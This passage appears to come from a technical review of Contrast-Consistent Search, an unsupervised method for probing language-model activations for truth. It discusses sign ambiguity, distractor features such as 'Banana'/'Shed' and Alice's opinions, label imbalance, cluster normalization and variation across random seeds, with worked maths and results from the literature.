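Farquhar and colleagues call choosing the better-scoring sign "truth-disambiguation". *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* points out that this choice extracts one bit of information from the test labels.

The one bit that sets the probe's sign makes little difference for a strong probe, because accuracies of 6% and 94% are easy to tell apart. It matters more for a weak probe, because best-sign accuracy can't fall below 50%. If a classifier guesses independently on each of N questions, its best-sign accuracy averages about 50% plus 40/√N percentage points. On the 400 test questions that Burns and colleagues used for most datasets, that is 52%, a small gain.

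Untrained probes gain far more because their errors are correlated across questions. A random direction that correlates with truth might score 75%, and its opposite, which is just as likely to come up, would score 25%. The raw accuracies average 50%, but the best-sign accuracies average 75%, the figure that *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports for untrained probes on some easy datasets.

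Choosing the sign separately for each test set can also hide a reversal. A probe might put true statements on one side in a set of film reviews and on the other in a set of news topics. If each set gets its own sign, both scores look good, but the probe would not work on a mixture of the two. Burns and colleagues treat the good transfer of CCS probes between datasets as evidence of a task-agnostic representation of truth. If they applied the best-sign rule separately to each target dataset, the transfer scores would support only the weaker claim that the same direction separates true from false in both datasets, possibly with opposite signs.

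Farquhar and colleagues faced this problem in an experiment on topic classification. Their prompts include a character, Alice, who names the topic of a text correctly except when it is a company. Half the texts are about companies, so a probe that tracks Alice's answers would have an overall accuracy near 50%, and the best-sign rule would set the sign almost at random. They therefore set the sign using only the texts on other topics and kept it for the company texts, where an accuracy well below 50% then indicates that the probe is tracking Alice's answers.

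### Fixing the sign with conjunctions

Burns and colleagues describe a way to find the probe's sign without labels, at least in principle. Suppose a probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22+59=237" on different sides. If it has separated true from false, exactly one of these statements is true, and we don't need to know which. Their conjunction, "cats are mammals and 22+59=237", must then be false, and their disjunction, which uses "or" instead, must be true. The false side is therefore the one where the probe puts the conjunction.

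The argument tolerates probe errors quite well, because a conjunction is false unless both of its statements are true. Suppose the probe's errors are independent and half the statements in the dataset are true. Joining a statement the probe labels true with one it labels false then gives a false conjunction 91% of the time at 90% accuracy and 76% of the time at 60% accuracy, compared with 75% for randomly chosen statements.

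The more important assumption is that the language model evaluates the conjunction and represents its truth along the same direction, with the same sign, as it does for simple statements. The forum post *CCS on compound sentences* tested something close to this with two 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. It used "and" or "or" to join simple answers from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, then applied probes trained on the simple answers to the compound ones. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations.

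| Test statements | Llama 2, CCS | Llama 2, untrained probes | Llama 3, CCS | Llama 3, untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 75.9 ± 6.0 | 60.2 ± 6.0 | 75.9 ± 2.6 | 65.4 ± 4.8 |
| Conjunctions | 74.8 ± 5.5 | 58.4 ± 5.8 | 75.0 ± 3.1 | 57.3 ± 5.0 |
| Disjunctions | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 56.4 ± 4.4 | 61.0 ± 2.7 | 55.1 ± 5.3 |

The probes lose only about one point of accuracy on conjunctions, which is encouraging. On disjunctions they do only a little better than untrained probes. The post suggests that "or" may be ambiguous to the model, since it can include or exclude the case where both answers are correct. That ambiguity wouldn't matter for finding the sign, because a disjunction of one true and one false statement is true on either reading.

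These figures may not test the sign. Untrained probes would average 50% without a choice of sign, so their scores of 55% to 65% imply that the evaluation used labels. If the sign was chosen separately for each kind of statement, the post's results show that the direction still separates true conjunctions from false ones. They don't show that the same side still means "true", which the argument requires.

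Centring also causes a problem when every conjunction in a batch comes from two statements on opposite sides. Nearly all of these conjunctions are false, so the right answer is nearly always "No", and centring the batch on its own would remove most of the truth signal along with the answer word. Adding the disjunctions of the same statements restores the balance, but then the word "and" or "or" predicts the right answer, and the probe might detect that word instead of truth.

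In the 2023 workshop paper *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang use conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. For anyone who has a few trusted labels, the conjunction argument is probably more useful as a cross-check than as the only way to set the sign.

### Platt scaling needs labels to settle the sign

The *CCS-Lib* package has a revised version of CCS that, according to Laurito and colleagues, uses "learnable Platt scaling parameters" to avoid the sign ambiguity. Platt scaling turns a classifier's score f into a calibrated probability that the label is 1. The *Probability calibration* page of scikit-learn's documentation gives the form as σ(A·f + B). A negative A reverses the sign of the score, so fitting A can correct a probe that has true and false swapped.

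Laurito and colleagues don't state whether they fit A and B with labels, but a line of algebra shows that the CCS loss alone couldn't do the job. Inserting the probe's score gives

σ(A(θ·x + b) + B) = σ((Aθ)·x + (Ab + B))

which is just another probe of the same form, with its own flipped twin. Fitting A and B to the unlabelled loss would leave the ambiguity where it was. If the scaling does resolve the sign, it must draw on labels or some other outside information. EleutherAI, to which several of the package's authors belong, openly used labelled examples to set the sign in its own follow-up to CCS, whose solution is an eigenvector and so has an arbitrary sign too.

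### How many labels it takes

The simplest method is to check the probe's answers on a few labelled questions and flip it if most of them are wrong. With an odd number of labels there are no ties. The vote picks the wrong sign if a probe that is right more often than not happens to be wrong on most of the labelled questions. For five labels and a probe whose accuracy with the right sign is a, the probability of this is

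(1 − a)⁵ + 5a(1 − a)⁴ + 10a²(1 − a)³

For a = 0.9, the three terms are 0.00001, 0.00045 and 0.0081, or about 0.9% in total. For a = 0.6, the total is about 32%.

| Labelled questions | 60% accurate probe | 75% accurate probe | 90% accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 25 | 15% | 0.3% | Below 0.001% |
| 101 | 2% | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |

Five labels are plenty for a strong probe. A probe that is 60% accurate needs roughly 135 to bring the risk of reading its answers backwards below 1%, and with that many, it may make more sense to train a supervised probe. A probe's accuracy isn't known in advance, but the vote gives a hint. A 5 to 0 vote suggests that the probe is strong, while a 3 to 2 vote is a reason to label more questions.

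These figures assume that the labelled questions are a random sample of the ones the probe is meant to answer. In practice, labels may exist only for easy questions, while the probe is meant for hard ones. The forum post *3 challenges and 2 hopes* proposes a general scheme in which unsupervised methods find candidate predictors on hard data and easy labels then pick out the truthful one. Choosing the probe's sign is the smallest case, with two candidates. Easy questions are useful for this because the probe is likely to be more accurate on them, but the chosen sign is valid for the hard questions only if "true" lies on the same side in both sets. This condition can fail, as in Farquhar and colleagues' topic experiment, where a probe that tracks Alice's answers would get the right sign from any number of labelled texts on other topics and still be wrong about the companies.

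## Many different probes can reach low loss

Many probes that sort texts by something other than truth can bring the CCS loss close to zero. Setting the sign only chooses between a probe and its opposite, so it can't help when training has found a probe that doesn't track truth.

### Why the lowest loss is not a single probe

A pair has zero loss only if both terms are zero, which means the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0. One text must therefore get exactly 0 and the other exactly 1. The sigmoid never reaches either value, so a linear probe can approach zero loss by making θ longer but never reach it. In the cat example, making θ twenty times longer lowers the loss from 0.169 to about 0.0000002.

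If some θ and b give one text in every pair a positive score and the other a negative score, scaling up both θ and b brings the loss on the whole dataset arbitrarily close to zero. Because every score is strictly positive or negative, a small enough rotation of θ doesn't change any of their signs. A whole cone of directions around θ can therefore approach zero loss too. At any given length, some of these directions have a slightly lower loss than others, but the loss approaches zero for all of them as θ and b are scaled up.

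With a suitable bias, all directions in such a cone give the same answers on the training pairs. Directions outside it can also approach zero loss while giving different answers. The number of such directions depends on the number of pairs and dimensions.

### How many sets of answers a linear probe can fit

With N training pairs, each built from one question, there are 2^N ways to answer all the questions "Yes" or "No". For 600 pairs, that is about 4 × 10^180 sets of answers, and only one of them is correct.

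Centring rules out the probe that answers "Yes" to everything and the probe that answers "No" to everything. The first calls every "Yes" text true and every "No" text false, so θ·x+ + b is positive and θ·x− + b is negative for every pair. But the centred activations average to zero within each group, so the average score in each group is b, which would have to be both positive and negative. The same contradiction excludes the second probe.

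If there are few enough pairs, a linear probe can fit any set of answers that includes both "Yes" and "No". Suppose k of the N pairs have the answer "Yes". The "Yes" text gets a score of N − k in those pairs and −k in the rest, and each "No" text gets the opposite of its partner's score. The scores of the "Yes" texts sum to k(N − k) − (N − k)k = 0, as centring requires, and those of the "No" texts also sum to zero. If the activations satisfy no linear relations except the two that centring imposes, some θ produces exactly these scores, and scaling θ up takes the loss towards zero.

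This argument needs at least 2N − 2 dimensions, because each pair contributes two vectors and centring removes two degrees of freedom.

| Model | Dimensions | Pairs up to which the argument holds | Training pairs under one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 1,024 | 513 | 600 (300 for COPA) |
| GPT-J | 4,096 | 2,049 | 600 (300 for COPA) |

Under a single prompt, a GPT-J probe could therefore fit any mixture of answers on any of the original datasets. A UnifiedQA probe could do so on COPA but falls just short of the guarantee on the others. However, Burns and colleagues pooled 8 to 13 prompts per dataset. If every question appears under every prompt, a probe sees between 4,800 and 7,800 pairs on most datasets, and the guarantee no longer holds for either model. A probe's actual freedom to fit arbitrary answers is probably between the single-prompt and pooled cases, since one question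 under eight templates is likely to produce eight similar displacements.

A low-loss probe can exist without training finding it. A probe that fits an arbitrary set of answers usually has to rely on directions along which the pairs differ very little. Suppose the two projections in every pair are 2 and −2 along one unit vector, and 0.1 and −0.1 along another. To reach a loss of 0.001 without a bias, θ needs a length of about 1.7 along the first vector and 34 along the second. Gradients are larger along the first, so training tends to use it first. But the original recipe can reach a length of 34. AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate of 0.01 per step, so a θ with 1,024 coordinates can move by about 0.3 per step, and training lasts 1,000 epochs. Training can therefore start with a prominent feature and then fit the remaining pairs along whatever other directions lower the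 loss, which would explain the overconfident outputs on held-out questions.

### The arbitrary-feature theorems

Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. Their first theorem states that the probe defined by

p(x+) = h(q) and p(x−) = 1 − h(q)

has the lowest possible CCS loss, and that its averaged answer p̃ equals h(q). The proof consists of inserting these values into the loss. The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms vanish. The function h could encode whether the answer is "Yes", whether the question has an even number of letters, or the result of a coin toss.

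Their second theorem starts from an existing probe p instead of constructing a perfect one. It uses the symmetric confidence loss and a continuous version of "exclusive or":

a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

When b is 0 this leaves a unchanged, and when b is 1 it turns a into 1 − a. Let f(q) be the answer that p gives, coded as 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", and let g(q) be any other set of answers. The transformed probe

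p′(x±) = p(x±) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)]

has the same loss as p and gives the answers g. It keeps both outputs of a pair where f and g agree and flips both where they disagree, which leaves the symmetric loss unchanged, as with the flipped twins. (The theorem fails for pairs with p̃ at exactly 0.5, because flipping a tie leaves a tie.)

For example, a probe might output 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.8 for "No" on the question "Is 22+59=237?", which is the right answer. Swapping these two outputs makes the answer wrong, but the loss on this pair is still 0.02. If the probe's other outputs stay the same, its total loss doesn't change either.

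The theorems cover arbitrary functions of the texts, including functions that simply look up each question in a list. They don't show that a linear probe can express the resulting function or that gradient descent would find it, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The theorems do show that low loss alone is no reason to expect truth. If CCS finds truth, the reason must lie in the activations, the prompt, the restriction to linear probes or the optimizer. In a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that the burden of proof should fall on those who expect linear probes to find knowledge and little else.

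### Inserting a feature that has nothing to do with truth

Farquhar and colleagues altered the prompts of datasets on which CCS normally works to see which features linear probes find in practice. They used film reviews (IMDB), yes-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and topic classification (DBpedia), with three models from 2022 or earlier: T5-11B, the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL, and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They trained 50 probes per setting and reported all of them instead of keeping only the one with the lowest loss. They also set weight decay to zero, so nothing in the training setup limited the length of θ.

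The simplest experiment added the word "Banana" to both texts of half the pairs, chosen at random, and "Shed" to both texts of the rest. The word comes after the answer and is unrelated to it. On Chinchilla and the film reviews, accuracy about the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" pairs from "Shed" pairs with 100% accuracy. Others did not, although the runs differed only in their random starting values. Principal component analysis and k-means, applied to the displacements, also detected the inserted word.

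The outcome depended on the dataset and the model. On DBpedia with Chinchilla, the right answer was more prominent than the inserted word, and CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. The inserted word affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, though its CCS probes were also split. On DBpedia with T5-11B, every unsupervised method stayed at chance while a supervised probe solved the task, so the truth was linearly decodable but not prominent enough for the unsupervised methods to find.

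### How such a probe can have low loss

A commenter on the forum post objected that the banana result looked impossible. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives them the same probability, close to 1 for half the pairs and close to 0 for the other half. The consistency loss is then about 1, five times the total loss of the best constant probe.

One of the paper's authors replied that the probe detects a combination of the inserted word and the answer word. It gives a high probability to texts with "positive" and "Banana" and to texts with "negative" and "Shed", and a low probability to the other two combinations. The outputs are then (1, 0) for a "Banana" pair and (0, 1) for a "Shed" pair, which gives zero loss. The averaged answer depends only on the inserted word. The first theorem constructs this probe.

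Centring removes the answer word, but it doesn't prevent this. A toy case with three numbers per activation shows why. The first number encodes the answer word (1 for "positive"), the second encodes the inserted word (1 for "Banana"), and the third is their product.

| End of text | Raw activation | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| negative. Banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
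| positive. Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative. Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

The displacement is (0, 0, 2) for a "Banana" pair and (0, 0, −2) for a "Shed" pair. Subtracting the two texts' vectors cancels the inserted word and leaves only the product. A linear probe can use the product if the language model represents it along a separate direction.

The commenter doubted that models do that. The author replied that plots of the activations' principal components showed such directions, though the plots were not in the paper. The commenter then ran tests on LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, expecting to disprove the claim. But linear probes detected the combination of two unrelated features with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case tried, including random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". The objection therefore no longer counts against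 the experiment, although Farquhar and colleagues did not use LLaMA-2-13B.

Better centring can't easily fix the problem, because the banana feature has the same form as the feature CCS is meant to find. Whether an answer is right depends on the combination of answer and review, since "positive" is true for a good review and "negative" is true for a bad one. CCS only works if such combinations survive centring.

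### Opinions instead of random words

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the effect of opinions, which real datasets contain, unlike random words at the end of each question. They inserted a sentence stating that a character called Alice thinks the review is positive, or negative, at random. On Chinchilla, CCS probes then predicted Alice's opinion with high accuracy but predicted the review's sentiment poorly, and this time the runs gave consistent results. T5-FLAN-XXL showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Such a probe need not represent anybody's beliefs, since, as Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote, it may only detect whether Alice's word and the answer word are the same.

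The topic experiment, in which Alice is wrong only about companies, rules out that shortcut because she gives no opinion on the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla answered wrongly about companies, as Alice does, and the rest gave the right topic. Nearly all the probes did well on the other topics. The clustering methods mostly gave the right topic. T5-FLAN-XXL also stayed accurate on companies, so this distractor was more realistic but less reliable.

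Farquhar and colleagues also changed prompts without inserting a distractor. On TruthfulQA, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths raised the accuracy of CCS on Chinchilla. The differences on the other models were smaller and less systematic. They argue that a method that detects truth shouldn't depend on such an instruction. This standard is too strict if the instruction changes how clearly the model represents the truth, and their plots show somewhat clearer true and false clusters with the instruction. Still, someone without labels can't tell which prompt gives the better probe.

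More recent tests support the basic finding with less artificial data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. For school-level maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, they changed a randomly chosen solution in one of three ways:

| Change to the chosen solution | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
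|---|---|
| A character agrees with it | Falls by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Stays within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Stays within 2 points |

The damage seems to grow with the prominence of the feature. Another test used politicians' statements labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, CCS's predictions matched political leaning more closely. The same was true of nearly all the other methods, including a supervised probe trained on easy true and false statements, so the weakness is not specific to the CCS loss.

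### Twenty orthogonal probes

The distractor experiments produce probes that give different answers, whereas *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* examines how many directions give good answers on ordinary data. Its procedure, recursive CCS, trains one CCS probe, then another whose θ must be perpendicular to the first probe's, and continues until there are 20 mutually perpendicular probes. The post credits the idea to Nora Belrose. It used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy.

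For UnifiedQA and a CCS probe trained on all these datasets together, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%, and accuracy fell only slightly over all 20 rounds. The counting argument can't explain this result, because fitting arbitrary answers to the training pairs would not produce right answers to other questions. The activations must contain many directions that correlate with truth.

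A second experiment in the post casts doubt on its description of the 20 probes as using completely different information. The experiment uses labels to compute the difference between the average activations of true and false texts, then removes this one direction from the data. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes then falls to about 50%.

The post's author gives an example in the comments that shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose all true texts lie at (1, 1, 1, 1) and all false texts at (−1, −1, −1, −1). A probe that reads any one of the four coordinates then classifies every text correctly. Removing one coordinate leaves three that still work, but removing the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) moves every text to the origin, where true and false texts can't be told apart. The four probes have perpendicular directions but give identical answers because the coordinates always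 vary together.

One of the method's originators made a similar argument in reply to the post. He wrote that the original paper never claimed to find a uniquely good direction, and that what matters is how many *functionally* different directions there are. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many different planes can separate them. He took the result of removing the difference of means as a sign that there is just one truth-like feature. He suggested sorting the texts by CCS's own answers and using the difference between the two groups' averages as an improved direction.

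The post argues that identifying the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits, because combinations of the 20 probes are often good probes too, and including or leaving out each one gives 2^20 combinations, about a million. This number matters only if the combinations give different answers. If one probe is 92% accurate on a test set and another is 91% accurate, they must agree on at least 83% of the questions, even if they never err on the same one. They would agree on about 84% if their errors were independent, and could agree on up to 99%. Measuring how often the 20 probes agree would therefore be more informative about the dispute than measuring their accuracies.

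If the probes agreed closely on these datasets, any of them would do for similar questions, but they might still disagree elsewhere. A feature such as "what a well-informed person would say" may coincide with truth on every test question and differ from it on harder ones. The originators of CCS hoped that language models contain only a few truth-like features, so that little extra information would be needed to identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what people believe helps a model predict the text they write, though they admit that they have no solid empirical evidence for this. They built a dataset around mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, hoping that CCS would recover those beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy.

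### When centring removes the truth

Every result so far assumes that the right answer is "Yes" about as often as "No". If the right answer is always "Yes", the correct set of answers is one of the two that a linear probe cannot give after centring. Training can still approach zero loss when there are few enough pairs, but only with answers that are partly wrong.

With a less extreme imbalance, a probe can still give the correct answers, but its loss is higher for a given length of θ. In the earlier toy case with nine "Yes" answers in ten, centring leaves the majority pairs with truth values of 0.2 and −0.2 and the rest with −1.8 and 1.8. The table compares a probe that uses this truth feature with one that uses another feature of the same raw strength that splits the pairs evenly. Both probes have a θ of length 4 and no bias.

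| Feature along θ | Loss for a majority pair | Loss for a minority pair | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, with 90% "Yes" answers | 0.096 | Below 0.000001 | 0.087 |
| Evenly split feature | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The evenly split feature would match truth's loss of 0.087 with less than a quarter of its strength. Imbalance therefore makes it easier for distractors to reach a lower loss than truth.

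Label imbalance can also make a probe's answers wrong when training does find the truth direction. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* gives an example with three pairs, only one of which has the answer "Yes". Centring shifts the texts so far that one false text ends up on the true side of its partner, and a probe pointing exactly along the truth direction gets 66.7% accuracy. In the post's experiments, performance dropped considerably once the split reached 20 to 80 on the film reviews and 10 to 90 on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, so moderate imbalance had a limited effect on these two datasets.

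Canavan and colleagues trained probes on maths solutions that were all correct or all incorrect, and tested how well the scores ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. Training only on correct solutions made CCS significantly worse, as the centring argument predicts. But CCS did as well with only incorrect solutions as with balanced training, or better, although centring should have removed the truth signal there too.

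One possible explanation is that centring removes only the average. If a model represents some incorrect solutions as more clearly wrong than others, truth still varies within the training set, and the probe can still learn from that variation. Correct solutions may vary less. The test also uses only the ranking of the scores, which doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount, so it would not detect the shift that ruins the answers in the three-pair example.

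In a more practical test, the probes had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. Canavan and colleagues measured the AUROC, the probability that a random safe sequence scores higher than a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. No method trained on the imbalanced data exceeded 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a separate, easy dataset reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 with the 8B model. Canavan and colleagues suggest roughly rebalancing the training data with a weak classifier, such as the model's own zero-shot answers, but warn that distractors could mislead this classifier too.

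### Centring within clusters

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues proposed a remedy for distractors in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). As Canavan and colleagues describe it, the method clusters the contrast pairs by their activations and normalizes each cluster separately.

The banana example shows why this can work. If one cluster contains all the "Banana" pairs, every text in it that ends in "positive. Banana" has the raw activation (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the cluster's average turns this into (0, 0, 0), and the same happens to the other three kinds of text. This removes the product that the distracted probe relied on. Whether the answer fits the review still varies within the cluster, so the truth signal remains.

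A linear probe that gives the same answer throughout any one cluster can no longer separate every pair. The banana probe is one example, since it answers "positive" for one cluster and "negative" for the other. This constraint excludes only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of answers in the counting argument, but that fraction includes the set that a prominent distractor would otherwise produce.

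However, the clusters have to follow the distractor. If they follow the sentiment of the reviews instead, one cluster contains only good reviews, and every text in it that ends in "positive" is true. Centring that cluster then removes truth, as it would in a dataset where every right answer is "Yes". Without labels, it is hard to check whether the clusters follow the distractor or the sentiment. Canavan and colleagues tried the method on part of their data and concluded that it did not meaningfully change their view of how hard these problems are to overcome.

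## How much the result changes with the random seed

Many directions can bring the CCS loss close to zero, so two runs that differ only in their starting values can produce different probes. How much the probes differ depends on which of their properties we compare.

### Three measures

The spread of accuracy is the easiest measure to obtain. The experimenter trains many probes with different seeds, scores each on the same test questions and takes the standard deviation or range of the scores. Because the questions stay the same, the spread comes from training rather than from differences in the test sample. Probes with the same accuracy can still disagree, since two that each get 75% of the questions right may be right about different ones.

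Cosine similarity compares the directions. For two probes θ₁ and θ₂ it is

|θ₁·θ₂| / (‖θ₁‖ ‖θ₂‖)

Taking the absolute value of the product removes the arbitrary sign. A value of 1 means both probes lie along the same line, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of 1/√1024, or about 0.03, so 0.3 is far more than chance would produce.

Agreement is the share of questions to which two probes give the same answer once their signs are aligned. It matters most to anyone who wants to use the answers, and it can be high even when the cosine between the probes is low. Each answer is the sign of θ·(x+ − x−), so the part of θ that lies along directions in which the displacements x+ − x− are tiny hardly affects the answers. Suppose the displacements are 10 or −10 along one axis, depending on which text is true, and only about 0.1 in size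 along a second axis. One probe points along the first axis, and another has components of 0.06 along the first and 0.998 along the second, so the cosine between them is 0.06. For the second probe, the first axis contributes 0.6 or −0.6 to the projection and the second axis only about 0.1 in size, so the first axis determines the sign and both probes give the same answers.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, compared CCS probes with the top principal component of the displacements. On film reviews with the DeBERTa model, the top component had an average cosine of only 0.06 with 20 CCS probes. Its accuracy was 95.0%, against 95.5% for CCS, so despite the low cosine, two classifiers with these accuracies must agree on at least 90.5% of the questions.

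Two probes can have a high cosine similarity and still disagree on many answers. If the displacements are only 0.2 or −0.2 along the truth direction but vary with a standard deviation of 2 along another direction, tilting a probe from the truth direction towards the other until its cosine with the truth direction is 0.95 changes about 38% of its answers.

If the displacements follow a normal distribution centred on zero, two probes agree on a fraction 1 − φ/π of the pairs, where φ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between their projections. If the displacements also vary equally in all directions, φ is the angle between the probes, so the cosine between them determines their agreement rate. A cosine of 0.78 then means 78% agreement. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a published cosine can't be converted into an agreement rate.

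None of the studies discussed below reports agreement between seeds, though Fry and colleagues suggest measuring it in future work. Farquhar and colleagues instead measured agreement between CCS and principal component analysis, averaged over ten CCS seeds. If the two methods had accuracies a and c and made independent errors, they would agree on a share ac + (1 − a)(1 − c) of the questions. The observed agreement was higher than that in every case.

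### Thirty seeds on nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem measured the spread of accuracy most directly. They trained probes from 30 random seeds on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, once with activations from the answer and once with activations from the full stop after it. These are single runs, not the best of ten, so the figures show what to expect from training once. All entries are accuracies in per cent.

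| Dataset | Answer: mean ± SD | Answer: min / median / max | Full stop: mean ± SD | Full stop: min / median / max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 91 ± 0 | 92 / 92 / 92 |
| Spanish–English translation | 99 ± 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 100 ± 1 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 ± 0 | 98 / 98 / 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 / 94 / 94 | 93 ± 0 | 92 / 93 / 93 |
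| IMDB reviews | 87 ± 0 | 86 / 87 / 88 | 87 ± 7 | 87 / 88 / 89 |
| ent_bank | 79 ± 10 | 84 / 86 / 87 | 82 ± 16 | 48 / 93 / 94 |
| snli | 71 ± 14 | 49 / 86 / 90 | 85 ± 6 | 81 / 85 / 93 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 51 / 55 / 68 | 48 ± 2 | 47 / 47 / 52 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 46 / 50 / 61 | 54 ± 7 | 45 / 57 / 68 |

The seed makes almost no difference on cities and Amazon reviews, but it can determine whether the probe is useful or useless on ent_bank, snli and RTE, which all concern what follows from given statements.

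For ent_bank at the full stop, the mean of 82% and standard deviation of 16 points describe the runs poorly. At least half of the runs scored about 93%, and the worst scored 48%. If every run had scored either 93% or 48%, about seven of the 30 would have had to score 48% to produce that mean. So most runs probably did well, a minority failed badly, and hardly any scored near the mean. On snli at the answer, the best and worst runs scored 90% and 49%, so they must have disagreed on at least 41% of the test questions.

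On RTE, by contrast, the median run is close to chance, and only a few runs do noticeably better. Results on COPA at the full stop are stable, with a standard deviation of 2 points, but their mean is 48%.

Some scores are below 50%, so Schouten and Bloem can't have picked whichever sign scored better on the test questions for each run. They must have set the sign some other way, because if it had been left to chance, about half of the cities probes would have scored around 1%.

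The averages and ranges come from two separate tables in their paper that don't fully match. For ent_bank at the answer, the mean of 79% is below the reported minimum of 84%. For IMDB at the full stop, the standard deviation is 7 points although the runs span only 2 points. The tables may describe different batches of runs. If so, one batch of 30 runs can look stable when another doesn't. Either way, the spread for these two entries is uncertain. The failures on ent_bank at the full stop and on snli at the answer appear in both tables.

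### One dominant feature or several

Schouten and Bloem explain the spread by the number of features on which the two texts of a pair differ. For each dataset they compute a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how consistently the two texts contrast along it. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the dataset isolates a single contrastive feature. On Amazon reviews the first eigenvalue clearly stands out. On COPA the first two do, and on snli the eigenvalues are even closer together. Schouten and Bloem find more even eigenvalues on exactly the datasets where CCS is less reliable.

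They looked more closely at COPA, which asks which of two options is the more plausible cause or effect of an event. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the options are that the guests were gracious and that they went hungry. The options differ in pleasantness as well as plausibility, and the top direction tracks sentiment. It picks the right answer only 53% of the time. The second direction is right 70% of the time, slightly more than the best of the 30 CCS runs at 68%. The model therefore represents something close to the right answer, but sentiment is more prominent and competes with it.

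A simplified case, worked out here from the loss formula and not tested experimentally, shows how such competition can make the outcome depend on the starting point. Suppose the texts of each pair differ in two unrelated features that lie along perpendicular directions, and the two texts are mirror images, so that their projections cancel. Let a and b be the sizes of the two features' contributions to a text's projection. The features reinforce each other in half of the pairs and oppose each other in the rest, so the loss of a bias-free probe is

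L = ½ σ(−(a + b))² + ½ σ(−|a − b|)²

When one feature contributes a = 0.5 and the other b = 0.3, the loss is 0.149. Raising a to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.132, but raising b to 0.4 increases it to 0.155, because the probe loses more confidence on pairs where the features oppose each other than it gains on the rest. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the larger contribution and shrinks the smaller one towards zero. The probe ends up relying on whichever feature contributes more at the start, and it can't switch later.

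At the start of training, each feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by a random component of θ. If one feature is r times as strong as the other, its contribution starts out larger with probability (2/π)·arctan(r). This probability is 50% for equally strong features, 70% for a ratio of 2, 87% for a ratio of 5 and 94% for a ratio of 10. Principal component analysis would find the stronger feature every time. The percentages agree with the topic experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which the CCS runs split while the clustering methods mostly found the right topic, but they aren't predictions, because real data contain many more features.

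The correlation between eigenvalues and spread doesn't establish that the failed runs on ent_bank and snli found a rival feature. It rests on nine datasets, one model and one layer. The published eigenvalues also come only from the answer token, whereas the largest spread, on ent_bank, occurs at the full stop. If a model represents truth only weakly on a hard dataset, that alone could produce flat eigenvalues, low accuracy and unstable runs. Schouten and Bloem didn't identify what the failed runs on either dataset had found.

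The distractor experiments by Farquhar and colleagues are better causal evidence because they added a second feature while keeping the model and dataset the same. The runs split between the two features with "Banana" and "Shed", but not when Alice stated her opinion outright, presumably because that opinion was prominent enough for the probe to find it from almost any initialization. A small spread across seeds therefore suggests one dominant feature, which may not be truth.

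### Whether different seeds find the same direction

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* also compares the directions CCS finds with ten different seeds on each of its datasets, all of which the model solves well. It concludes that CCS always finds roughly the same direction, at least for UnifiedQA and for GPT-J on film reviews.

"Roughly" is used loosely here. The post describes a cosine of 0.4 as already quite big in 1,024 or 4,096 dimensions. It is big compared with chance, at about 13 times the typical cosine between random directions in 1,024 dimensions and 26 times in 4,096, but the two directions are still 66 degrees apart.

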